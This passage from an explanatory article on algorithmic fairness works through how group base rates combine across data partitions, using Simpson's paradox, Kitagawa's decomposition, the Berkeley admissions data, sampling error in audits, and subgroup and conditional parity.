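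The audit's figures give a rough idea of how much this could explain. Across the Chicago data, lenders denied 35.3% of applicants in the lowest income quarter and 15.1% in the highest. Even if every Black applicant in Cluster 3 had come from the lowest quarter and every white applicant from the highest, those rates would produce a gap of only 20 percentage points. Denial rates differed more by debt. Lenders denied 67.2% of applicants with a high debt-to-income ratio and, by calculation, about 16% of the rest. At these rates, debt alone would produce the gap in Cluster 3 only if about 57% of its Black applicants and 9% of its white applicants had high debt ratios. That is unlikely, because the clustering had already put many of the most indebted applicants in Cluster 2.

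The features could still have a combined effect, and denial rates may follow a different pattern in Cluster 3 than in the whole city. But the conclusion seems more plausible than the argument for it. Comparing the two groups' average incomes and debts within Cluster 3, or matching individual applicants, would test it much better.

Even a successful test would not establish discrimination. Rathod and colleagues acknowledge that the data contain no credit scores, so they cannot fully separate discrimination from legitimate risk, yet they write that "discrimination persists" after controlling for the four features. The records include the purpose of each loan, but the clustering did not use it. Cluster 3's small loans and low loan-to-value ratios suggest that many of its applicants already owned their homes and wanted to refinance or borrow against them. If Black and white applicants wanted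 different kinds of loans, and lenders deny some kinds more often, that would account for part of the gap.

### Using clusters to find missing variables

*FairTest* (2015) describes a tool that searches for subpopulations with an especially strong link between group and outcome. In the Adult dataset, 12% of Black people and 25% of white people had high incomes, a difference of −13 points. The tool found stronger disparities among people under 42 who worked fewer than 55 hours a week, particularly federal employees. For women, it found some of the strongest disparities among the better educated.

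Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, proposed finding clusters where the groups' error rates differ most and measuring more variables there. They split a group's prediction errors into three components. Bias comes from a model that is too simple for the data, and variance comes from a limited training sample. Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features, and missing variables are a major cause of it. If noise differs between groups, the best model for those features has unequal error rates, and equalizing them without new information makes the model worse for at least one group.

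Chen and colleagues compared errors across occupations in the Adult dataset, using a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. In executive and managerial jobs, which made up 12% of the sample, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54% of high-earning women and 46% of high-earning men. They suggested that the available features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that dividing managerial jobs into finer categories might help, but they did not test this.

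A cluster with a large base rate difference doesn't necessarily have the most unequal errors. In the example, 26% of men and 9% of women outside managerial jobs had high incomes, but the gap in missed high earners was only 8 percentage points, compared with 25 among managers.

In a second experiment, a model predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Black and Hispanic patients had nearly the same death rate, 10.9% and 10.3%, but the model's error rates for the two groups were very different. Chen and colleagues grouped the notes by topic and found that error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups for cancer patients, and from 5% to 20% for cardiac patients.

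More records of the same kind can reduce variance but do not supply a missing variable. On Adult, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 records cut the gap in false negative rates by 40%. Chen and colleagues estimated that, even with unlimited records, gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and about 8 points in false positive rates would remain.

### Fair clustering balances groups, not labels

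Fair clustering algorithms address a different problem, which is finding clusters in which each group's share is close to its share of the whole dataset. Park and colleagues describe two measures of success. *Balance* is the lowest ratio, across all clusters, of the smaller group's size to the larger group's size. *Gap* is the largest difference, across all clusters, between the fractions of each group's members that end up in a cluster.

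Neither measure uses the label. Part C's ratio is 1, the best possible, and Part A's is only 0.25, although only Part A has equal base rates. Fair clustering can still help measure base rates, because it avoids clusters with too few members of one group for a reliable estimate. Equalizing the base rates would require a constraint that uses the labels.

### Variation across American states

A dataset can be split into parts by state, without an algorithm to find them. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) builds a set of prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, a large annual census survey, with separate data for the fifty states and Puerto Rico. The tasks include predicting whether a working adult earns more than $50,000 and whether a low-income person has public health insurance.

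The evidence on states concerns predictions, not labels. Nationally, an ordinary income model gave positive predictions to white people 17.7 points more often than to Black people. Enforcing parity with separate cutoffs for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. Base rate differences that vary by state would produce this pattern, but so would group sizes that vary by state, because mistakes about a small group hardly affect overall accuracy.

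Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi (2022), in *Context matters for fairness*, list each state's racial composition and overall label rate for the income task in 2019. About 51% of the people in Maryland's data earned more than $50,000, compared with 28% in Arkansas and 12% in Puerto Rico. The label rates are not split by race, but they limit how large a gap between groups can be. In Puerto Rico, Black people's base rate could be at most about 14 points below everyone else's, because so few people there have a positive label. In Maryland the limit is about 66 points. The same $50,000 threshold therefore allows much larger gaps in some places than in others. Group sizes also vary widely. Montana's data include only 20 Black people, too few to estimate their base rate precisely.

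Ghodsi and colleagues also measured how similar the states are, using features but no labels. The version of the measure they chose is the squared distance between two states' average features, which is again the distance between centroids. They conclude that this distance and the label rates together describe well how fairly a national model performs in each state. But in their summary of three states, North Carolina was the closest to the other states overall and had the largest violation of equalized odds, at 0.35. The violation, which adds the gaps in false positive and false negative rates, was 0.17 in Idaho, which was in the middle, and 0.30 in Massachusetts, which was the farthest away.

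*FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2025) provides datasets for testing models that several institutions train together. It also measures labels directly, dividing the income records of Louisiana and Wyoming into five parts each and comparing label rates across groups. The gaps by race were consistently larger than the gaps by sex. However, the measure takes the largest gap among all the racial categories, and some of these may contain few people, which tends to make it larger. In models' predictions, the gap by sex was larger in 22 states and the gap by race in 29, but the researchers had deliberately removed records to strengthen the biases, so these counts are weak evidence about the states' original data.

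Label rates can also vary between states without much difference between groups. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on California's public insurance data and tested them on eight states. Coverage rates in the raw data were very close across groups but much lower in Florida, Georgia and Texas than in the other five states. One likely reason is that these three states did not adopt the full expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

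Group membership can be relevant to coverage even when groups have similar overall coverage rates. In the 2025 comparison described above, race and ethnicity helped predict insurance among people with the same recorded features. One group can have higher coverage than another among some kinds of people and lower coverage among others, so the differences partly cancel out in the overall rates.

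## How the parts' label rates combine in the whole dataset

Combining different kinds of people in one dataset can also create a gap between groups, even when none of the dataset's parts has one.

Part B of the invented dataset has 500 people and a base rate difference of 0, like Part A, but its group sizes differ and its label rate is lower.

| | Part A | Part B | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
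| Protected people | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Positive labels among them | 40 (40%) | 80 (20%) | 120 (24%) |
| Other people | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Positive labels among them | 160 (40%) | 20 (20%) | 180 (36%) |
| Base rate difference | 0 | 0 | −12 points |

The difference between the groups' base rates is 0 in each part, so any average of the two differences is also 0, yet the difference in the combined data is −12 points. A group's base rate in the whole dataset is the average of its rates in the parts, weighted by the share of its members in each part. These shares differ between the groups. Four fifths of the protected group are in Part B, where 20% of labels are positive, while four fifths of the others are in Part A, where 40% are positive.

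Combining parts can also hide gaps. The invented Part D reverses the two groups' counts from Part C. In Part D, 140 of the 250 protected people and 60 of the 250 others have positive labels, so the difference is +32 points. In C and D together, 200 of the 500 people in each group have positive labels, so the difference is 0.

### A split based on covariance

We can use the covariance formula from the start to work out exactly where the −12 points come from. Let w_k be the share of all records in part k, q_k the share of that part's people in the S=1 group, and y_k the part's overall label rate. Without the subscript, q and y are the corresponding values for the whole dataset, and Σ is a sum over all parts.

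By the definition of covariance, the average of S×Y inside part k is Cov_k(S,Y) + q_k × y_k. Averaging this over the parts and subtracting q × y gives

Cov(S,Y) = Σ w_k × Cov_k(S,Y) + Σ w_k × (q_k − q) × (y_k − y)

This is the law of total covariance. To turn it into a statement about base rates, replace each covariance with its formula, divide by q(1−q) and reverse the sign:

p0 − p1 = Σ w_k × [q_k(1−q_k) / q(1−q)] × (p0k − p1k) − Σ w_k × (q_k − q)(y_k − y) / q(1−q)

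The sum before the minus sign is the within-part term, which combines the base rate differences inside the parts. The rest is the between-part term, which is negative when the unprotected group is concentrated in parts with high label rates.

For A and B together, the within-part term is 0. The others make up 80% of Part A, 20% of Part B and 50% of the whole dataset. The label rate is 40% in Part A, 20% in Part B and 30% overall. The covariance between parts is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−0.3) × (−0.1) = 0.03. Dividing by 0.25 and reversing the sign gives −12 points.

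The weights in the within-part term add up to 1 if every part has the same mix of groups, and to less than 1 otherwise. In A and B each weight is 0.5 × 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.32, for a total of 0.64. If both parts had a difference of −10 points, the within-part term would be only −6.4 points, and the other −3.6 points would be in the between-part term.

### Kitagawa's version

In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a split without this problem. Demographers wanted to know, for example, how much of the difference between two populations' death rates came from their different age distributions. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives her formula in full.

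Let a0k be the share of all protected people who are in part k, and a1k the same share for the others. Each group's base rate is then the sum of a × p over the parts. For any single part, multiplying out the brackets confirms that

a0k×p0k − a1k×p1k = (a0k + a1k)/2 × (p0k − p1k) + (p0k + p1k)/2 × (a0k − a1k)

Adding up the parts gives

p0 − p1 = Σ (a0k + a1k)/2 × (p0k − p1k) + Σ (p0k + p1k)/2 × (a0k − a1k)

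The within-part term is now a true average of the parts' differences, because its weights always add up to 1. The between-part term multiplies each part's typical label rate by the difference between the shares of the two groups' members in that part. For A and B it is 0.4 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = −0.12, which is again the whole difference of −12 points.

When the loan example is partitioned by income level, Part C's −32 points come entirely from the between-part term in the unequal-incomes version and entirely from the within-part term in the unequal-approval version.

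Kitagawa's method needs only the counts and rates for each part, not individual records. Hospitals that can't share patient files could use it together if each reports its counts by group and label. Economists more often use a regression method that Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published separately in 1973, without knowing of Kitagawa's work. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that the regression method can reproduce Kitagawa's results exactly if the outcome is yes or no, all explanatory variables are categorical and the regressions are ordinary linear ones.

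Fairness researchers call Kitagawa's between-part term "explained" bias when it is computed on decisions instead of labels. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives this formula and classifies the rest of the gap as illegal discrimination. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) gives the example of natives and immigrants whose acceptance rates differ partly because their education differs.

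The formula gives a between-part term for any partition, so calling that term "explained" requires a separate judgment about which attributes count as explanations. For a salary decision, the 2023 survey would treat working hours as an explanation of a gap between men and women, but not whether the records list someone as a husband or a wife.

### Simpson's paradox and the Berkeley admissions

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women who applied for graduate study. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell examined the figures by department in a 1975 article in *Science*. The case became the standard illustration of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a population vanishes or reverses within its subpopulations.

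The University of Toronto's *Berkeley Graduate Admissions Data* has exact counts for six departments. The table numbers the departments because their usual letters, A to F, would clash with the names of the invented parts. Admission is the positive label and women are the protected group. The differences are calculated from unrounded rates.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted | Base rate difference |
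|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% | +20.3 points |
| 2 | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% | +5.0 points |
| 3 | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% | −2.9 points |
| 4 | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% | +1.8 points |
| 5 | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% | −3.8 points |
| 6 | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% | +1.1 points |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% | −14.2 points |

Women had the higher admission rate in four departments, and their rate was less than 4 percentage points below men's in the other two. But just over half of the men, and only 7% of the women, applied to Departments 1 and 2, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants.

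The Berkeley data show an amalgamation paradox, in which the figure for the whole lies outside the range of the figures for the parts. The overall difference of −14.2 is well below the lowest departmental difference of −3.8. This category is broader than full reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) uses "association reversal" only for cases where no subpopulation shares the direction of the whole, and Departments 3 and 5 do share it. A and B together are an example of Yule's association paradox, where the association is zero in every part but not in the whole. The encyclopedia cites early Covid-19 data as an example of a full reversal, because Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall but a lower one in every age group.

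The part of Berkeley's −14.2 points that lies within departments depends on the weights used to average the six departments' differences. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, weight each department by its total number of applicants, which gives average admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. The table compares this weighting with four others, all calculated from the exact counts.

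| Weights for the departments | Within departments | Between departments |
|---|---|---|
| Where the women applied | +0.1 points | −14.3 points |
| Covariance form | +1.4 points | −15.6 points |
| Kitagawa's average of both groups | +3.6 points | −17.8 points |
| Total applicants | +4.3 points | −18.4 points |
| Where the men applied | +7.1 points | −21.3 points |

In all five versions, the shortfall for women comes from differences between departments. The size of women's advantage within departments varies a good deal across the versions because of Department 1. In Kitagawa's version, Department 1 contributes 3.7 points and the other five departments together contribute −0.1, for a total of 3.6. Only 108 women applied to Department 1, so it counts for little when the weights follow the women's applications. If every department had admitted women at the same rate as men, 555 women would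 have got in, compared with the actual 557. Freedman and colleagues conclude that the process, if anything, ran against men, but the evidence for that nearly disappears without Department 1.

The counts are not enough to determine whether the university treated women fairly, because they don't include applicants' qualifications or women's reasons for applying where they did. Knowing that a gap lies between departments also isn't enough to determine whether it is acceptable.

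### When the parts' differences do average out

Simpson's paradox requires the groups to be spread unevenly across the parts. If protected people make up the same share of every part, the between-part term is zero and the whole dataset's difference is the average of the parts' differences, weighted by size. Medical researchers create this balance by assigning patients to a treatment at random.

Equal label rates help too, but less. Parts A and C both have 40% positive labels, so the between-part term in the covariance form is zero. Together, their base rates are 28.6% and 46.2%, a difference of −17.6 points, while the simple average of their separate differences, 0 and −32, is −16. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, equal label rates rule out a reversal, but the difference in the whole dataset can still be smaller than the difference in any part.

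Full reversals are probably rare. In simulations by Pavlides and Perlman, which the encyclopedia cites, the probability was 3% or less. According to the encyclopedia, this result may not fully carry over to real datasets, which researchers can divide in many ways. A reversal is the extreme case, but a between-part term of a few points can arise just because a group is more common in some hospitals or states than in others.

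These formulas also hold for predictions, with Ŷ in place of Y. This matters in federated learning, where several institutions, called clients, train a model together without pooling their records. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) treats Berkeley's departments as clients to show that averaging a model's fairness across clients can't certify that it is fair overall. It also proves that, for suitable measures, the overall unfairness has an upper limit that depends on the unfairness at each client and how much the clients' data differ.

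*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that even the best possible correction at every client can leave a disparity overall, and that a classifier with no disparity overall can still have one at individual clients. For example, a perfect classifier on Parts C and D has a parity gap of 0 overall but −32 points in one part and +32 in the other. *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) accordingly sets separate limits on the parity gap for each client and for all clients together.

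### Adding a part to a training set

An engineer who adds records to a training set combines two parts, the existing data and the new records. Suppose a training set T has 400 protected people, 80 of them with positive labels, and 600 others, 240 of them with positive labels. The base rates are 20% for protected people and 40% for the others, a difference of −20 percentage points.

Write pT0 and pT1 for these base rates, and pC0 and pC1 for the base rates in the candidate part, whichever part that is. Let λ0 be the candidate's share of all protected people after the addition:

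λ0 = protected people in the candidate / protected people in T and the candidate together

The protected group's new base rate is a weighted average, (1 − λ0) × pT0 + λ0 × pC0, so it moves by λ0 × (pC0 − pT0). The same holds for the other group with λ1. The base rate difference therefore changes by

λ0(pC0 − pT0) − λ1(pC1 − pT1)

Part E, the last of the invented parts, has 400 protected people, 40 of them with positive labels, and 100 others, 10 of them with positive labels. Both of its base rates are 10%. This is what happens when the engineer adds each part to T on its own:

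| Part added | Its own difference | Effect through protected people | Effect through the others | New difference in T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +4.0 | 0 | −16.0 points |
| B | 0 | 0 | +2.9 | −17.1 points |
| C | −32 | +1.5 | −4.7 | −23.2 points |
| D | +32 | +13.8 | +4.7 | −1.4 points |
| E | 0 | −5.0 | +4.3 | −20.7 points |

This is arithmetic about labels, and a model trained on the larger set need not follow it exactly.

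All five parts have 500 people, and C and D also have the same group sizes and overall label rate. But the base rate differences between groups in C and D have opposite signs, which determines whether T's gap widens by about 3 points or nearly closes.

Parts A, B and E all have a difference of 0, but their effects differ. Part A raises the protected group's base rate from 20% to 24% and leaves the others at 40%. Part B lowers the others' base rate to 37.1% and leaves the protected group at 20%, so the gap shrinks without any improvement in the protected group's rate. Part E has the same group sizes as Part B but half the label rate, and it widens the gap. It lowers both groups' base rates, but the protected group's falls further because Part E doubles the number of protected people and adds only a sixth to the number of others.

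So three properties of a part determine its effect: the sign of its base rate difference, the sizes of its groups, and its label rates relative to the data already there. If a part has the group sizes of B and E and equal base rates, adding it leaves T's gap unchanged at a label rate of 12% and widens the gap below that. At 68%, it would close the gap, with both groups at 44%, and above 68% the protected group would have the higher base rate.

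A part can improve T's difference even if its own difference is worse. For example, a part with 400 protected people at a base rate of 60% and ten others at 90% has a difference of −30 points. Adding it brings T's difference to −0.8 points, because the ten others hardly affect their group's rate. Rejecting every part with a large negative difference would exclude this one.

The part's own difference is enough to judge its effect on the gap only when the part has the same mix of groups as T. Then λ0 and λ1 are equal, and the formula simplifies to λ × (the part's difference − T's difference), so a part with a difference of 0 always narrows the gap.

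The effects also aren't additive. Part A improves T by 4.0 points and Part B improves it by 2.9, so adding the effects would give a T of −13.1 with both parts. The actual value is −16.0, the same as for Part A alone to one decimal place. Once Part A is in the training set, the protected group's base rate is 24%, and Part B's 400 protected people lower it again. Anyone who adds parts one at a time has to recalculate the effect of each remaining part after every addition.

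### Removing a part

Removal reverses the calculation. Let pR0 and pR1 be the base rates in the part that the engineer removes, and let μ0 and μ1 be the number of people removed from each group divided by the number who remain. The difference changes by

−μ0(pR0 − pT0) + μ1(pR1 − pT1)

where pT0 and pT1 are the base rates before the removal. The signs are opposite to those for adding, because taking out people with a high label rate lowers the average of those who stay.

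The divisor is also different. A λ can never exceed 1, but a μ can be any size because a removal may leave very few people in a group. Removing Part B from the combined data of A and B takes out 400 protected people and leaves 100, so μ0 is 400/100 = 4, while μ1 is 100/400 = 0.25. The change is −4 × (0.20 − 0.24) + 0.25 × (0.20 − 0.36) = 0.16 − 0.04, or +12 points. The difference between the groups goes from −12 points to 0, although there was no difference within Part B. The removal also discards four fifths of the protected people, and with only 100 left, any estimate of their base rate becomes less precise.

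## Judging a model's fairness on part of the data

People who test a finished model often see only part of the data, such as one hospital's patients, one region, a test slice (test records that share some feature) or a fold (one of the equal portions used for cross-validation). A parity gap on such a part depends on the people in it as well as on the model, so the gap alone is weak evidence about the model.

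The table below gives four results on Parts A and C. Model 1 has a true positive rate (TPR) of 80% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 10% in every group, as in the earlier examples. Model 2 is the classifier with a gap of −20 points on Part A, assuming all its positive predictions are correct. Model 3 predicts positive for 75 people from each group of Part C and makes as few mistakes as that allows.

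| | Base rate difference | Parity gap | TPR, protected / others | FPR, protected / others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 on Part A | 0 | 0 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% |
| Model 1 on Part C | −32 points | −22.4 points | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% |
| Model 2 on Part A | 0 | −20 points | 25% / 75% | 0% / 0% |
| Model 3 on Part C | −32 points | 0 | 100% / 54% | 8% / 0% |

An auditor who saw only the parity gaps would pass Model 1 at one hospital and fail it at the other, although at both it treats people with the same label alike, regardless of group. Model 2 misses three quarters of the people with positive labels in the protected group and only a quarter of those in the other group, yet its parity gap on Part A is close to Model 1's on Part C. Model 3 satisfies parity but misses almost half of the people with positive labels in the unprotected group.

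### A procedure for one part

The following steps separate these cases:

1. Count the people in the part by group and label, which gives four numbers.
2. Calculate the base rate difference and its standard error.
3. Calculate the parity gap and its standard error, and compare the gap with the base rate difference.
4. Compare the groups' true positive rates, and then their false positive rates.

If a model has equal error rates across groups, the gap in step 3 should be close to (TPR − FPR) times the base rate difference. If the gap differs from that value by more than chance would explain, the error rates must be unequal, and step 4 shows which ones differ.

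Steps 2 and 4 need labels. A hospital that has just started using a model may have predictions for its patients but no outcomes yet, so it can't tell whether a gap resembles Model 1's or Model 2's. The labels must also be trustworthy, because if they record biased decisions, a model can match them equally well in both groups and still repeat the bias.

### Sampling error

Suppose the people in a part are a random sample from a larger population, such as everyone a hospital will treat over the coming years. With n0 protected people and n1 others, the standard error of the base rate difference is

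√[ p0(1 − p0)/n0 + p1(1 − p1)/n1 ]

The standard error is roughly how far the sample's base rate difference typically lies from the population's. In samples that aren't too small, the two differences are within two standard errors of each other about 95% of the time. The same formula works for the parity gap, with rates of positive predictions in place of base rates.

Part C's base rates are 24% and 56%. With 25 people sampled per group, the difference between the rates has a standard error of √(0.1824/25 + 0.2464/25) = 0.131, or about 13 points, and with 250 per group it is about 4 points. An observed difference of −32 points is therefore compatible with a true difference between about −58 and −6 points in the small sample, and between about −40 and −24 in the large one.

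The size of the smaller group largely determines the precision. A part with 25 protected people and 475 others has as many people as Part C, but at the same base rates its standard error is 8.8 points, about twice Part C's. An auditor who checks twenty hospitals should expect about one to fall outside its 95% range by chance.

Comparing error rates is the most informative step of the procedure, but it is also the least precise and needs even more data, because each rate is calculated from only some of the people. Among 25 protected people with a base rate of 24%, only six have a positive label, and among 25 others with a base rate of 56%, fourteen have one. If the model's true positive rate is really 80% in both groups, the standard error of the observed difference is about 20 percentage points.

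In a very small group, an error rate may be undefined. If an auditor samples ten people from a protected group with a base rate of 24%, there is a 6% chance that none of them has a positive label, in which case the true positive rate is zero divided by zero. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) counted such cases for 21 metrics. Base rates and rates of positive predictions have no undefined cases because their denominator is the whole group.

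Briscoe and colleagues also propose a test for small groups, which uses the rates of a larger reference group to calculate the scores a group of the smaller size would get by chance. In their example, the reference group's accuracy is 75% and a group of 100 people scores 80%. A group of that size that matched the reference would score 80% or less about 90% of the time, so the five-point difference is unremarkable.

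### Why absolute gaps are too large in small samples

A signed gap from a random sample is correct on average because overestimates and underestimates cancel. Taking the absolute value of each gap prevents this cancellation, so the absolute gap is not correct on average.

If both groups in a population have Part A's base rate of 40%, the true difference is 0. The absolute difference still averages about 11 points in samples of 25 people per group and 3.5 points in samples of 250 per group. This upward bias is strongest when the true gap is small compared with the standard error. It almost disappears for a gap like Part C's in a large sample, where the sample difference hardly ever has the opposite sign to the true one.

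In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that this problem affects many common measures of disparity. Measures that use absolute values are affected because, by Jensen's inequality, the average of absolute values is at least the absolute value of the average. Taking the largest gap among several groups increases the overestimate. With five groups of 25 people and a true base rate of 40% in each, the highest and lowest observed rates differ by about 23 percentage points on average.

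The Wyoming data that Heilmann and colleagues divided into five parts probably contain an example. The label gap by sex was between 21 and 27 points in all five parts, but the largest gap by race varied from 40 to 100 points. A gap of 100 points means everyone in one racial category had a positive label and nobody in another did, which is very unlikely for any sizeable group in an income dataset.

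Lum and colleagues recommend a correction that uses the variance of the groups' rates instead of an absolute gap. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the mean of the rates' squared standard errors, so an auditor can estimate that mean and subtract it. Bootstrapping, which measures uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, adds more noise, which Lum and colleagues' "double-corrected" estimator also subtracts. On the Adult income data, uncorrected measures showed statistically significant disparities between groups, but the corrected one did not. This doesn't prove that the groups were equal, since a small sample can also hide a real gap.

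An auditor could avoid the bias by leaving out small groups, but Lum and colleagues object that this excludes already marginalised people from the audit. In the Adult data, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 members. An auditor can keep such groups in by reporting the signed gap with its standard error.

### Folds with the same composition

In cross-validation, engineers divide the training data into folds, train on all but one, test on the remaining one, and repeat for each fold. They often use the results to choose a model's settings. If they divide Part C into ten folds at random, each fold has about 25 people from each group, and its base rate difference will typically be about 12 points away from −32. A setting might then look fair because of who happened to be in the test fold.

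Stratified splitting removes this source of noise by fixing the composition of each fold. Stratifying by label alone would put 20 positive labels among the 50 people in every fold but would not fix how many of them belong to each group. Stratifying by group and label gives every fold 25 protected people, six of them with positive labels, and 25 others, fourteen of them with positive labels. Every fold then has a base rate difference of exactly −32 points. The folds agree because the engineers split the data that way, so their agreement is not evidence about the wider population.

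Minatel, da Silva and colleagues (2023), in *Data stratification analysis on the propagation of discriminatory effects in binary classification*, tested whether this leads to fairer models. They used twelve datasets and six algorithms, and chose each algorithm's settings by five-fold cross-validation. They either left the folds unstratified or stratified them by label, group, or both. They then retrained each model on all the training data and scored it on a separate test set. The score combined F1, a standard measure of predictive performance, with between-group ratios for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds.

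Stratifying by both gave the highest average score on nine of the twelve datasets, including one tie. Its average over all datasets was 1.54, compared with 1.51 for stratifying by either one alone and 1.49 for not stratifying. The advantage over the other three methods was statistically significant at the 10% level, which is a lenient standard. On a bank-marketing dataset, stratifying by both gave the lowest score of the four. The score combines accuracy with several kinds of fairness, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was in parity. Still, stratifying takes almost no extra effort, and the argument for it doesn't depend on this experiment.

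### Small gaps and large ratios

Sampling error affects gaps and ratios differently. In the healthcare scenarios of the September 2026 benchmark *FairLens*, one model's gap between Black and Asian people was only 0.8 points, but the ratio was ninefold. In the same scenarios, LLaMA-3.2-Vision had adverse rates of 46.2% for women and 58.0% for men, a gap of 11.8 points but a ratio of only 1.3.

Judging fairness takes both the ratio, which better shows how unevenly a rare harm falls, and the gap, which better shows how many people it affects. For every 1,000 answers about each group, the first model would produce eight more adverse answers for Black people, while LLaMA-3.2-Vision would produce 118 more for men.

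The ninefold ratio is also very uncertain. In the benchmark, the model answered six relevant questions about each of 171 Asian and 353 Black faces, and the 0.1% adverse rate for Asian people comes from a single answer. One more adverse answer about an Asian face would have cut the ratio to about 4.6. The difference between the two rates is less sensitive to a single answer, and its standard error would be roughly 0.2 percentage points if the answers were independent. They probably weren't, because each face accounts for six of them, and *FairLens* gives no confidence intervals. Even so, the difference is probably real.

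### Comparing two models on the same people

Two models tested on the same people have the same base rates, so the base rate difference can't explain why their gaps differ. Chouldechova and G'Sell (2017) used this in *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* to compare the COMPAS risk score with a simple rule that rates defendants by their number of prior offences. On 6,150 defendants from Broward County, COMPAS was right 66% of the time and the rule 64%. They rated similar shares of defendants as high-risk, 39% and 42%, but their ratings differed in 32% of cases.

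Chouldechova and G'Sell then searched for subgroups where the models' racial gaps in false positive rates differed most. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the data by whichever feature gives the strongest evidence of such a difference, and stops when no further split is significant or the subgroups would become too small. It found seven subgroups, defined by sex, age and the seriousness of the charge. Among young men, COMPAS had a large racial gap and the simple rule had almost none. The overall comparison did not show these differences.

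They attribute part of the variation in false positive rates between subgroups to different rates of reoffending. Those rates can't explain differences between the two models within one subgroup, because the defendants are the same for both.

### Parity overall and parity within subsets

A model can satisfy parity on a whole dataset and violate it on every part, as a perfect classifier does with Parts C and D. People can also exploit this, and *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls one such tactic subset targeting. An advertiser shows a product to equal shares of two groups, but picks people who are likely to want it from the first group and people who almost certainly don't from the second. Exposure to the advertisement satisfies parity, but nearly all the customers come from the first group.

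Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe a related problem with combinations of sensitive attributes. In their example, race and gender are independent and each divides the population in half. A classifier gives positive predictions to all Black men and all white women, and to nobody else:

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
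| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by gender both show parity, but no Black woman or white man gets a positive prediction.

It would be impossible to demand parity for every conceivable subgroup, because the people whom an imperfect classifier gets wrong are themselves a subgroup. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the check to subgroups that a chosen family of rules can define from the sensitive attributes, such as all combinations of race, gender and disability. For each subgroup g, they require

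P(g) × |P(Ŷ=1) − P(Ŷ=1 | g)| ≤ γ

where P(g) is the subgroup's share of the population and γ is the tolerance. For Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The weighting by size prevents small samples from triggering false alarms, but it also weakens the protection for small groups. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and never gets a positive prediction would contribute only 0.005 if the overall rate is 50%.

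The number of combinations grows so quickly that checking each one soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is essentially equivalent to learning to predict the classifier's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. Any rule in the family that predicts them better than a constant guess points to a subgroup with an unusual rate. The problem is computationally hard in the worst case, but ordinary methods such as regression often work in practice.

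Their remedy turns training into a game between a Learner and an Auditor. The Learner proposes a classifier with few errors, the Auditor finds the subgroup with the worst violation, and the Learner tries again with an added penalty for that violation. After many rounds, the result is a random mixture of the Learner's classifiers. They prove that one version of the game gets close to the most accurate mixture that meets the constraints, if both players can solve their learning problems.

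They tested a simpler version on records of 1,994 American communities, with violent crime as the outcome and 18 sensitive attributes, mostly related to race. This version approximately equalized false positive rates across a very large family of subgroups while keeping some predictive power. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a follow-up study in 2019 found that common fairness methods often achieve parity for each attribute separately but still violate it substantially for combinations of attributes.

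Base rates matter for these subgroups too, because a perfect classifier would reproduce the pattern in the table if the labels followed it. Kearns and colleagues avoided this problem in the experiment by comparing false positive rates, which involve only people with negative labels.

### Conditional demographic parity

Another approach is to compare only people who are alike in some relevant respect. Conditional demographic parity holds for a feature L if, at every value l of that feature,

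P(Ŷ=1 | S=0, L=l) = P(Ŷ=1 | S=1, L=l)

Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, illustrate the difference from ordinary parity with invented loan decisions:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
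| All | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Overall approval rates are equal, but at every income level women's rate is 20 points lower. Their higher incomes hide this.

Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders divide a gap like this into explained and unexplained discrimination. When the data is split by income level, Kitagawa's formula gives an explained part of +20 points, which is the lead women would have if approval depended on income in the same way for everyone. The unexplained part is −20 points, so the overall gap is 0.

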